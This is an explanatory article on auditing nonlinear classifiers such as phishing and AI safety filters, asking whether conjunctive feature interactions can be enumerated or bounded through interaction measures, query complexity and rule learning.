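# Auditing nonlinear classifiers: can conjunctive features be enumerated or bounded?

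## What is a conjunctive feature, and why does it make a classifier hard to audit?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers that learn from data compute a number from the input, called the score, and compare it with a fixed threshold. The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. If an email filter blocks a message whenever the score exceeds the threshold, its blocked region contains every message it would block, including messages nobody has written yet.

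A test shows what a classifier does on one input, but an auditor wants a statement about all inputs, either an enumeration or a bound. An enumeration is a complete list of the combinations of features that can change the decision. A bound is a proven limit on the score over a whole set of inputs, and it doesn't require listing the combinations. Auditors with white-box access can read the classifier's weights, while those with black-box access can only query it. Such statements are probably most needed for safety filters, the classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system.

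Conjunctive features make both aims harder to achieve. A conjunctive feature is a combination of two or more feature values that changes the classifier's output only when all of them are present. It is one kind of interaction, which is any part of the score that can't be written as a sum of contributions from single features. The order of an interaction is the number of features it involves. The difficulty is easiest to see by comparison with a classifier whose score has no interactions.

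### The easy case: a linear score

Take five yes/no features of an email, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- x1: the message names a bank
- x2: it asks for a password
- x3: it has a link
- x4: it sets a deadline
- x5: it comes from a known sender

In a linear classifier each feature adds its own contribution to the score, whatever the other features are. For n features the score is

s(x) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

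where b is a constant. Apart from that constant and the threshold, n weights describe the classifier completely.

Suppose the auditor wants the lowest score on a box, meaning all inputs in which each feature xi lies between a lower limit li and an upper limit ui. No contribution depends on any other, so the auditor can push each feature to its worst end separately:

lowest s = b + Σ min(wi·li, wi·ui)

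A linear classifier's score is lowest when every free feature with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every free feature with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Calculating this minimum exactly takes n small steps for n features. For example, suppose a filter has five yes/no features with weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1, has b = 0, and blocks messages that score above 2.5. If a message names a bank and asks for a password (x1 = x2 = 1), its lowest possible score is 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 3, so the filter blocks all eight such messages. With a thousand yes/no features there would be 2^998 such messages, but the proof would still require only one sum.

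Listing such conjunctions is manageable too. The pair "names a bank, asks for a password" is a minimal sufficient reason for this filter to block, because the two features together guarantee a block whatever the other features are, but neither does so alone. For linear classifiers, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest such reason in log-linear time, about the time it takes to sort the weights. It also shows how to list the rest with polynomial delay, which means that the wait for each new reason grows at most polynomially with the number of features, although the full list may be very long. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that similar questions are NP-hard for random forests, Boolean multilayer perceptrons and binarized neural networks, so every known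 method can take exponential time in the worst case. However, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that logical encodings find single explanations for random forests efficiently in practice.

### A filter that a one-at-a-time audit misses

Now keep the five features and change the rule. The phishing filter blocks a message when

(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4 and not x5)

The classifier blocks a message that names a bank and asks for a password. It also blocks a message with a link and a deadline unless the sender is known. These five yes/no features allow 32 inputs. The first condition covers 8 and the second covers 4, with one input in common, so the classifier blocks 11 inputs.

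No single feature is enough to trigger a block, so an auditor who starts from a message with none of the five features and switches them on one at a time will see all five test messages pass. Combinations of features can still trigger a block, so the auditor would be badly wrong to conclude that the features are harmless. The results also depend on the starting message. An auditor who tests only mail from known senders will never see the second condition operate, even after trying every combination of the other four features, because x5 = 1 disables it.

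The simplest rule with this character is exclusive or, XOR for short, which is true when exactly one of two features is present. No linear score can produce it. Khapra, in *Linearly Separable Boolean Functions*, writes the requirements as four inequalities on a constant w0 and two weights:

- neither feature present: w0 < 0
- only the first: w0 + w1 ≥ 0
- only the second: w0 + w2 ≥ 0
- both: w0 + w1 + w2 < 0

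Adding the two middle lines gives 2·w0 + w1 + w2 ≥ 0. Adding the outer two gives 2·w0 + w1 + w2 < 0, which is a contradiction.

The same argument shows that no linear score can reproduce the phishing filter. Suppose one did for mail from unknown senders, where θ is the threshold less the constant. The filter must block bank plus password and link plus deadline, so w1 + w2 > θ and w3 + w4 > θ. It must pass bank plus link and password plus deadline, so w1 + w3 ≤ θ and w2 + w4 ≤ θ. The first pair makes the sum of the four weights greater than 2θ and the second pair makes it at most 2θ, which is a contradiction. The linear filter with weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1, for example, wrongly blocks any message from an unknown sender that names a bank and has a link.

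When the score contains an interaction, minimizing it one feature at a time can give the wrong answer. For example, if the score is x1 + x2 − 3·x1·x2, setting either feature alone to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, so an auditor who considers the features separately would leave both at 0 and report a lowest score of 0. With both set to 1, the score is −1. In general, the worst value for one feature depends on the values of the others, so the auditor has to search over combinations.

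### Minsky and Papert's theory of order

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) is the classic statement of these limits. It analyses an early learning machine that adds up weighted outputs from simple detectors and compares the total with a threshold. Much of the theory had appeared two years earlier in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), which defines the order of a property as the smallest number of input points each detector must be able to examine jointly for a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs to recognise that property.

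Their use of "order" describes the decision after the threshold, whereas the order of an interaction describes a term in the score. A single AND has order 1 in their sense, because the linear test x1 + x2 > 1 computes it, and XOR has order 2. A lone conjunction in the decision is therefore no obstacle to a linear audit, but several conjunctions are an obstacle when a classifier combines them, as the phishing filter does, in a way that no single weighted sum of individual features can copy.

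Linear rules avoid that obstacle and are easy to audit, but very few rules are linear once there are several features. With two yes/no features, 14 of the 16 possible rules are linear, all but XOR and its opposite. With five features, only 94,572 of roughly 4.3 billion rules are linear, or about one in 45,000, according to *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. This ratio does not predict how often a trained model will be nonlinear, because learned classifiers are not random draws from the set of all rules.

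Papert (1988) wrote that the book had demonstrated only serious limitations of one-layer perceptrons, though readers in the 1970s took it as proof that neural networks were a dead end. A network with a layer of units between input and output can compute XOR. But the extra layers that let a network represent conjunctions also remove the separate contributions that made the linear score easy for an auditor to check.

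### Listing and bounding can come apart

Minsky and Papert proved that every rule on yes/no features equals exactly one weighted sum of conjunctions, so a complete list of conjunctions always exists in principle. But that list may not be useful. Their extreme case is parity, the rule that is true when an odd number of features is present. Any weighted sum of conjunctions that recognises parity must include a term for every possible set of features. By their count, storing the weights takes more memory than listing the inputs the rule accepts, so an auditor would be better off with the inputs.

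They also showed that combining two simple rules can produce a complex one. Their example divides the features into three equally large groups, A, B and C. One rule holds when a message has more features from A than from C, and another when it has more from B than from C. Both are linear. The rule that requires both at once has no bounded order, meaning that as the groups grow, any single weighted sum that computes it needs terms that combine more and more features. Bruce and Easdown later amended the proof in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (2009).

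This is a serious problem for an auditor trying to list small conjunctions, but it hardly matters for bounding if the auditor knows the two parts. The combined rule holds on an entire box exactly when the lowest value of each linear score on that box clears its threshold, and the auditor can calculate both lowest values with the formula for the linear case. The size of the conjunctions in a rule is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about the rule, and the form in which the auditor receives the rule can matter more.

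The two kinds of result also differ in what an auditor can do with them. Suppose someone proves that the phishing filter passes every message from a known sender that does not ask for a password. This bound covers eight inputs and is a useful assurance for people who send such mail. But an auditor would not learn from it that a bank's name and a password request form a trigger, or that a deadline plays any part. The auditor would learn both from the complete list of two conditions, and could also use it to answer the original question, because x2 = 0 rules out the first condition and x5 = 1 rules out the second.

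### How many combinations there are

With five yes/no features, an auditor can try all 32 inputs, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A classifier with 1,000 such features has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 8.25 trillion sets of five. At a thousand queries a second, testing each pair once takes a little over eight minutes, while testing each set of five once takes about 260 years.

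These figures understate the number of candidates because they count only which features take part, not whether each must be present or absent. The phishing filter's second condition, for example, requires the absence of a known sender. Each set of five features has 32 patterns of presence and absence, which brings the total to about 264 trillion. An auditor may be able to rule out many candidates with one test, but whether that helps enough depends on what the auditor can assume about the classifier.

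### Three things called a feature

So far, "feature" has meant a yes/no fact about a message. Real text classifiers do not come with a list of such facts, and researchers use the word for at least three different things.

The word "feature" can refer to three things. It can mean a piece of the input, such as the presence of a word. Work on formal explanation uses this sense, and in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) each feature corresponds to one input neuron. It can also mean a coordinate of an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word or part of a word. Finally, it can mean a direction the network has learned in its internal activations, where the activation's extent along that direction tracks some concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several kinds of internal feature alone, from single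 neurons to nodes in a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Learned directions generally do not correspond to single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions. It compared a random subset of these features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The features also did not align with individual coordinates of the model's internal state.

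An answer for one kind of feature can therefore be false for another. A network might learn one direction for "names a bank and asks for a password" and a second for "link and deadline from a stranger", with a last layer that adds the two and blocks the message if the sum is above zero. The score is linear in these two directions, with no interactions, but in terms of the five original features it is still the phishing filter with its conjunctions. The worry is realistic because, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains, an internal feature corresponds to an often highly nonlinear pattern in the input. The example's yes/no features have the same problem at the level of words, because "asks for a password" is itself a combination of words, and people can phrase the request in many ways.

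Embedding coordinates cause a different mismatch, because replacing one word moves many coordinates at once and most points in a box of coordinates correspond to no word. A bound over the box may cover an enormous number of inputs that nobody could type and still miss a synonym whose embedding lies just outside it.

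## How is an interaction between features defined and measured?

An interaction can be defined as any part of a score that a sum of one-feature contributions can't reproduce. This definition determines whether a score contains interactions, but not how many there are, which features they involve or how large they are. Researchers have several measures for these properties, which can disagree about the same classifier. An auditor's report that two features don't interact therefore means little unless it names the measure that gave zero.

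### The Möbius expansion

The most direct measure uses the weighted sum of conjunctions that, as Minsky and Papert proved, is unique for every rule on yes/no features. The weight of each conjunction in it is a Möbius coefficient. For a set of features S it is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where f(T) is the score of a message that has the features in T and no others, and |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair the formula has four parts: the score with both features, minus the score with only the first, minus the score with only the second, plus the score with neither.

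For the phishing filter there is a shortcut. Let the score be 1 for a block and 0 for a pass, and write A = x1·x2 and B = x3·x4·(1 − x5) for the two conditions. "A or B" equals A + B − AB, because A + B alone would count a message twice when both conditions hold. Multiplying out gives

f = x1x2 + x3x4 − x3x4x5 − x1x2x3x4 + x1x2x3x4x5

The two rules expand into five terms. The first term is the bank-and-password rule, and the second is the link-and-deadline rule without its exception. The third adds the exception for known senders. The fourth prevents double counting, and the fifth cancels the fourth when the sender is known, because only one rule applies then. The last three terms are corrections, and an auditor who read them as triggers would look for three rules that the filter doesn't have.

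There can be far more interaction terms than rules. A filter that blocks any message containing at least one of ten words is a simple linear rule, but its Möbius expansion has 1,023 terms, one for every non-empty set of the ten words. Prime implicants, the smallest conjunctions that guarantee the output, correspond more closely to rules than interaction terms do, and finding them is a separate problem.

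The expansion captures effects that word-by-word scores miss. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) apply it to a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, and the pair has a strongly positive one. All the coefficients together give a score of +0.98. Removing "never" removes every term that contains it, and the score drops to −0.96.

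### The Fourier expansion

The Fourier expansion uses parities in place of conjunctions. For a set S, let χS equal +1 when a message has an even number of the features in S and −1 when it has an odd number. The score is then

f(x) = Σ F(S) · χS(x), summed over all sets S

and each Fourier coefficient F(S) is the average of f·χS over all possible inputs. A yes/no feature xi equals (1 − χi)/2, so the AND of two features is

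x1·x2 = ¼ − ¼χ1 − ¼χ2 + ¼χ12

The Fourier expansion of an AND of k features has 2^k coefficients, one for each subset of the features, and each has size 2^−k. The AND of ten features therefore has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of just under 0.001 each, but only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, equal to 1. An auditor who kept only the large Fourier coefficients would discard the whole conjunction. Parity on ten features has two nonzero Fourier coefficients and 1,023 nonzero Möbius coefficients. Whether a classifier has "few interactions" therefore depends partly on the expansion.

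The phishing filter has five Möbius terms but 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients. The constant coefficient is 11/32, the share of inputs the filter blocks. Three coefficients have size 7/32, seven have size 3/32 and the remaining 21 have size 1/32.

The Fourier form's main attraction is that it tolerates noise. A Möbius coefficient of order ten is a signed sum of 1,024 scores, so small errors in the scores can add up, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say they prefer the Fourier form for this reason when estimating interactions in large language models. They explain that the Möbius conjunctions overlap and amplify noise, while the parities are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero.

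### Functional ANOVA

Unlike the two previous expansions, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) accounts for how often each combination of features occurs. It writes the score as the sum of a constant, a function for each feature, a function for each pair, and so on. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can explain. This requires every function to average to zero along each of its features when inputs are weighted by how common they are.

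When the features are independent yes/no variables and each value is equally likely, functional ANOVA coincides with the Fourier expansion. The pure interaction is then an XOR with weight −0.25 in an AND and +0.25 in an OR. Lengerich and colleagues take this to mean that AND and OR don't contain distinct kinds of interaction. The two functions also have identical single-feature effects, so they differ only in the constant and the sign of the XOR.

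The functions add up to the score, and for independent features their variances add up to the variance of the score, so each function accounts for a share of it. In the phishing filter, single features account for 54% of the variance, pairs for 35% and larger sets for 10%, although no single feature triggers a block on its own. Single features have a share because the presence of each one changes the average probability of a block. A known sender lowers it, and each of the other four features raises it. So a report that "single features explain most of the model's behaviour" can be true even when every trigger in the filter is a conjunction.

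Variance shares also make rare triggers look unimportant. A single feature that adds 1 to the score has a variance of 0.25 when it is present half the time, while a conjunction of ten such features that also adds 1 has a variance of about 0.001. Both can push a message over the threshold, and the rare one may well matter more for a safety filter.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a measure that needs only the ability to query the model. It starts from partial dependence: fix one or two features at chosen values, take the other features from each row of a dataset in turn, and average the model's scores. Call the result Fj for one feature and Fjk for a pair, each shifted to have mean zero. Then

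H²jk = Σ (Fjk − Fj − Fk)² / Σ Fjk²

with both sums over the dataset. H² is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects don't capture. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, H² is 1/3 for an AND of two features and 1 for XOR. In the phishing filter it is 1/3 for bank and password, which belong to the same rule, and 1/59 for bank and link, which don't. Friedman and Popescu also define a version for triples, and a one-against-all version that tests whether a feature interacts with anything.

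It is hard to tell from H² how strong an interaction is. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that nobody has established which values count as high or low. The paper describes the statistic as standardised between 0 and 1, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that it can exceed 1, which can happen when features are correlated.

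The division can make a trivial interaction look large when a pair has almost no effect on the score, because the denominator is then tiny. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) fitted boosted trees to a standard simulated dataset and found that H missed the true interaction between x1 and x2 and ranked two pairs of irrelevant variables highest. In a similar simulation, *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that most of the false interactions disappeared without the division. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested dividing by the variance of the whole score when only influential interactions matter.

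In these simulations, an interaction counts as false if it is absent from the process that generated the data, but a fitted model can still contain it. An auditor of a deployed filter wants to know about such interactions too, since the filter will act on them. Friedman and Popescu's significance test has the same limitation, because it tests whether an interaction is real in the world. It also requires training new models on artificial data without interactions to see what values of H arise by chance, which an auditor with access to a single finished model often can't do.

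A more serious worry for the auditor is that H can be zero even when features interact. Suppose a filter reacts only when ten features occur together, and the auditor computes H for two of them. H can be above zero only if some row of the dataset contains the other eight. If none does, the averages used to compute H stay constant as the two features vary, and the auditor sees no interaction.

### Shapley interaction indices

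A third family of measures comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a payoff among players who produce it jointly. Here the features are the players and the score is the payoff. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the score when the feature joins the others in a random order. Interaction indices extend this to pairs and larger sets, up to a maximum order that the analyst chooses. They rest on the same four-part difference as the Möbius coefficient of a pair, but take it in the presence of other features:

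Δij(T) = f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T)

The set T is the context. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares the main versions. Grabisch and Roubens's Shapley interaction index averages the difference over all contexts. Its single-feature values are the ordinary Shapley values, which add up to the full change in score between no features and all of them, so the total can differ from that change once the pair values are added.

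*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index whose values sum to the full change in score. It gives each set below the maximum order its Möbius coefficient and divides the remainder among the sets at the maximum order. Faith-Shap, proposed by Tsai and colleagues, finds the polynomial of the chosen order that best fits the score over all subsets. It requires an exact fit for the empty set and the full set, so its values also sum to the full change in score.

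The AND of three features shows the difference. With a maximum order of two, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Each feature | Each pair | Total of the six values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The classifier does not respond when only two of the three features are present, so the Möbius zeros are correct, but a list that stopped at pairs would miss the conjunction. The other three rows indicate an interaction but attribute it to the wrong sets. Shapley-Taylor also gives the same values to a different score, (x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)/3, which does respond to each pair, so an auditor with only the order-two list can't distinguish that score from the classifier.

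Interaction indices can disagree even on the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues construct a game with eleven players in which a group of two or more earns one unit per member, less 0.1 for every pair in the group. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. They argue that the true pairwise effect should be close to −0.1, and criticise Shapley-Taylor for valuing single players only by what they achieve alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for inflating interactions. Each criticism is fair by its own standard, and an auditor probably does best to treat these indices as ways of ranking suspected interactions.

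### A zero can be an average

A filter that blocks when at least two of three features are present has the score x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − 2x1x2x3. Every block requires a pair of features, yet Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the Shapley interaction index of each pair is zero. Faith-Shap at order two also gives each pair zero. The pairwise Fourier coefficients are zero too, as is the pairwise H-statistic when the features are independent and evenly balanced.

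The average is zero because positive and negative interactions cancel. Δ12 is +1 when the third feature is absent, because the filter then blocks only if both of the others are present. It is −1 when the third is present, because either of the others is then enough and the second adds nothing. Shapley-Taylor avoids the cancellation in this case and gives 1/3 per pair. The one-against-all version of H² gives 1/4 for every feature, so an auditor who ran it first would at least know to keep looking.

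Strictly, two features have no interaction only if Δij is zero in every context. The Möbius and Fourier expansions then contain no term with both features, and all the averages above are zero. Checking this for the five-feature filter takes eight contexts per pair. A classifier with 1,000 features has 2^998 contexts per pair, and a sample of them can reveal an interaction but can't prove that there is none.

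### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers compute log-odds, a score that can take any value, and then convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a filter might have log-odds −4 + 3x1 + 3x2 and block when the probability exceeds one half.

| | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction Δ12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
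| Decision | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same filter has no interaction, a moderate one or a pure AND, depending on which output the auditor records. An interaction can also be absent in probability but present in log-odds. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.7 with both, the interaction is zero in probability and −0.54 in log-odds. Lengerich and colleagues discuss a simpler case, the product X1·X2, whose logarithm is the sum log X1 + log X2.

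Kang, Erginbas and colleagues explain a cancer-diagnosis model's probability, while Kang, Butler and colleagues explain a sentiment classifier's log-odds. Because these scales differ, the two papers' interaction counts are not directly comparable.

For listing, this means that a claim of "no interaction" is incomplete unless the auditor specifies the scale. Bounding depends less on the scale, because converting log-odds to a probability never changes which of two messages scores higher. If the score is additive on any scale that preserves this order, the auditor can find the worst case on that scale one feature at a time, as with the linear filter, and then convert the result. Interactions that appear only in the probabilities therefore don't prevent the auditor from proving a bound.

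### What replaces a removed feature

All these measures compare the score with and without certain features, so the analyst has to choose how to remove a feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues replace a removed word with a vector of zeros or an out-of-vocabulary word, and a removed number with its training average. Kang, Butler and colleagues replace a removed word with a mask token. Other analysts delete the word or average the score over plausible substitutes.

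The choice of comparison message can create or erase an interaction. Suppose the phishing filter blocks a message with a link and a deadline from an unknown sender. If the auditor compares it with an empty message from an unknown sender, the explanation is the pair of link and deadline. If the empty message is from a known sender, the unknown sender counts as a third feature, so the explanation is a triple and the Möbius coefficient of the pair falls to zero. If the comparison message names a bank and asks for a password, the filter already blocks it, so adding the link and deadline changes nothing.

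An analyst who averages over substitutes for missing features must also choose how to draw them. They can be drawn from the dataset regardless of the features that stay (marginal removal), or limited to values that fit with those features (conditional removal). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that, of the two, only marginal removal guarantees that Shapley-Taylor gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use. For example, if messages that name a bank usually ask for a password, a filter that reads only the password request will seem to respond to the bank's name under conditional removal. Marginal removal avoids this by creating combinations of features that seldom or never occur in the data. Statisticians usually count that as a defect because the model is extrapolating, but it is less clearly a defect when testing a safety filter, because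 an attacker may send exactly such a message.

Masking tests on text are also limited to variants of the sentence tested. The sentence about her acting has six words, so an auditor could check all 64 ways to mask it. Finding no interaction in those variants wouldn't rule one out if a seventh word were added or any of the six were replaced with a synonym.

### Correlated features

When features tend to occur together, we can't tell from the data alone how much of their effect is joint. In the extreme case, a message contains a bank's name exactly when it contains a password request. Then x1, x2 and x1·x2 are equal on every message, so an effect of the pair fits the data exactly as well as an effect of the bank's name alone.

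A milder version of this problem affects models that contain an explicit table of scores for each pair of features. An analyst can subtract an amount from one row of the table and add it to the matching single-feature effect without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues remove this ambiguity by "purifying" the model. Their algorithm repeatedly subtracts the weighted average of each row and column from the interaction table and adds it to the matching single-feature effect, until every average is zero. The result is the functional ANOVA, which is unique unless the weights are degenerate, as in the extreme case above.

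In a model of California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Purification fixed this, but the result still depends on the weights, which represent the assumed distribution of inputs. In a model that mimics COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, Lengerich and colleagues found that the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the choice of weights.

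For an AND of two features that are each present half the time, the pure interaction accounts for 33% of the variance if the features are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9 it accounts for about 5%, although the classifier is the same. The H-statistic misses the interaction entirely if half the messages in a dataset have both features and the other half have neither. H is then exactly zero, because the two separate effects add up to the joint effect on every message in the data.

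Lengerich and colleagues regard the true data distribution as the correct one for interpreting a model. That is reasonable for studying how the model treats ordinary cases, but harder to defend for a filter that faces deliberate evasion. A sender who learns that bank names and password requests nearly always appear together can send one without the other, and a small interaction measured on ordinary traffic does not establish how the filter will respond.

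## How many tests does it take to find every conjunction?

Suppose an auditor can only send messages to a filter and see whether it blocks them. The number of messages needed depends mostly on how many features the auditor can assume a rule involves. Without such an assumption, the auditor has to try every message.

### The worst case

An auditor is testing a filter on n yes/no features, and the filter has passed every message so far. If the auditor has sent fewer than 2^n different messages, at least one remains untried. A filter that blocks only an untried message would have given the same answers, so the auditor can't rule it out, however cleverly they chose the messages. If the blocked message is equally likely to be any of the 2^n, then testing q different messages finds it with probability q/2^n. For 1,000 features, trying every message takes about 10^301 tests.

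Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state the same limit for language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of possible messages grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length, and any sound black-box verifier needs on the order of that many queries in the worst case. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 messages of ten tokens.

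The filter in this argument has an unusual rule, a conjunction that requires a particular value for each of the n features. If the auditor can exclude rules that long, finding every conjunction takes far fewer tests.

### What a limit on order buys

Now assume that every rule is a conjunction of at most k features that blocks a message whatever its other features are. If the auditor sets each of the n features by tossing a coin, the message contains a given pattern of k values with probability 2^−k. The chance that N such messages all lack the pattern is (1 − 2^−k)^N, which is at most e^(−N/2^k).

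There are C(n,k)·2^k patterns, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n, roughly n^k/k!. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that the messages miss some pattern is therefore at most

C(n,k) · 2^k · e^(−N/2^k)

which falls to 1 at about

N = 2^k · (k ln n + k ln 2 − ln k!)

Another 2^k·ln(1/δ) messages reduce the chance of a gap to δ. For k = 10, about 7,100 extra messages reduce it to one in a thousand. The table gives N for 1,000 yes/no features. For comparison, it also gives the smallest possible number of tests when each position in a message can hold any of 100,000 tokens.

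| Features in the rule | Random tests, yes/no features | Time at 1,000 tests a second | Fewest tests, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,060 | 1 second | 10^25 |
| 10 | 62,000 | 1 minute | 10^50 |
| 20 | 115 million | 32 hours | 10^100 |

Testing every set of five features with random messages takes a second instead of 260 years, because each message contains a pattern for every set. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a million features would need about 2,200 tests for k = 5. Rule length matters far more, since each additional feature in the rule roughly doubles the number of tests.

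If the messages contain every pattern and the filter passes them all, the auditor has proved that no conjunction of k or fewer features forces a block. Software testers call this idea t-way testing. They build a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters occurs at least once. *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning* (Khadka, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three yes/no parameters. The tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair of values, but covering every triple takes all eight possible tests. The four tests all contain an even number of 1s, so a filter that blocks odd counts would pass them.

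A carefully designed array can be smaller than a random one, but it can't have fewer than 2^t tests, because any t yes/no features have 2^t patterns and each test contains only one of them.

### Why tokens are so much worse

The same reasoning explains the last column of the table. Any two positions in a message can hold 100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion pairs of tokens, and each test covers only one of those pairs. At a thousand tests a second, covering them all would take nearly four months. Covering every combination of tokens at five positions would take at least 10^25 tests, however the auditor designs them.

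Most real rules probably don't depend on exact positions. If a rule only requires certain words to occur somewhere in a message, a message of 1,000 different words contains 499,500 pairs, and about 10,000 messages might be enough to cover all 5 billion pairs in the vocabulary. The minimum is about a million messages for triples and 10 billion for sets of five. This is far fewer tests than position-dependent rules require, but the messages would be long strings of unrelated words, and a working filter would probably block many of them for reasons other than the rule the auditor is looking for.

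### From a blocked message to a rule

A blocked message of 1,000 features shows that some rule applies to it but not which features the rule involves. Repeated halving can find them if the filter is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never turns a block into a pass. Angluin and Chen (2006), in *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, give the procedure:

1. Start with a blocked message and treat all its features as suspects.
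2. Remove half of the suspects and send the message again.
3. If the filter now passes it, the removed half contains a feature that the block needs. Put that half back and continue the search inside it.
4. If the filter still blocks it, leave that half out for good and search the other half.
5. When one suspect remains, keep it in the message and repeat the search for the next feature, until the features found are enough to cause a block.

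Identifying each feature takes about log2 n queries, so a rule of k features takes about k log2 n. With 1,000 features, that is about 50 queries for a rule of five and 200 for a rule of twenty. There is little room for improvement, because telling 8.25 trillion sets of five apart with yes/no answers takes at least 43 queries. Triggering a long rule is much harder than identifying it, since it takes about a million random messages on average to trigger a given rule of twenty features.

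When a classifier has several rules, one can mask another. For mail from unknown senders, the phishing filter blocks any message that contains a bank's name and a password request, or a link and a deadline. The auditor starts with a message that has all four features and removes the bank's name and the password request. The filter still blocks the message, so the auditor discards both features and then identifies the link and deadline rule. That rule is correct, but the auditor misses the other one because the first step removed its features.

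Known senders cause a different problem because they make the filter non-monotone. Removing "known sender" from a message with a link and a deadline turns a pass into a block, so the inference in step 4 no longer holds. A general remedy is unlikely. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) cites a result by Angluin and Kharitonov that, for unrestricted rules of this kind and under cryptographic assumptions, choosing the queries does not help a learner find even an approximately correct rule.

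### Proving that the list is complete

Learning theorists call an OR of ANDs a DNF, short for disjunctive normal form. A DNF is monotone if none of its conditions requires a feature to be absent. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* studies several types of query a learner might use. A membership query asks whether the filter blocks a particular message. An equivalence query proposes a complete list of rules, and the reply either confirms the list or gives a message it misclassifies.

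With both membership and equivalence queries, listing the rules of a monotone filter is easy. The auditor proposes an empty list and receives a blocked message that the list doesn't explain. The auditor then removes the message's features one at a time, restoring any whose removal lets the message through. The remaining features form exactly one rule, which the auditor adds to the list before proposing the list again. For m rules and n features, this takes m + 1 equivalence queries and at most mn membership queries, so 20 rules over 1,000 features take 21 equivalence queries and at most 20,000 membership queries. Angluin and Slonim note in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* that the task takes exponential time with equivalence queries alone, and show that an expected O(mn²) queries are enough even if half the membership queries go unanswered.

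An auditor has nobody to answer the equivalence queries. Random testing can replace them, but it only estimates how often the list is wrong on messages of the kind tested.

Membership queries can prove a list complete, but the number required can grow exponentially with the number of rules. For mail from unknown senders, the auditor needs to see four messages pass: bank plus link, bank plus deadline, password plus link, and password plus deadline. If one of these remained untested, the filter could have a third rule consisting of exactly that pair. In general, the auditor has to test every maximal passing message, which is one that the filter would block if it gained any further feature. Each has to be tested because a rule made up of exactly its features would change the filter's answer only for that message. A filter with 20 rules of two features each, none of them overlapping, has 2^20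 maximal passing messages, or about a million. With 40 such rules, it has about a trillion.

Dualization is the step from the list of rules to the list of maximal passing messages. In 1996 Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published an algorithm that takes two partial lists and either confirms that they account for every message or finds one that they miss. It runs in N^o(log N) time, only a little worse than polynomial, where N is the combined size of the lists. Working out what to test next is therefore feasible as long as the lists are short, but the list of maximal passing messages can be exponentially longer than the list of rules.

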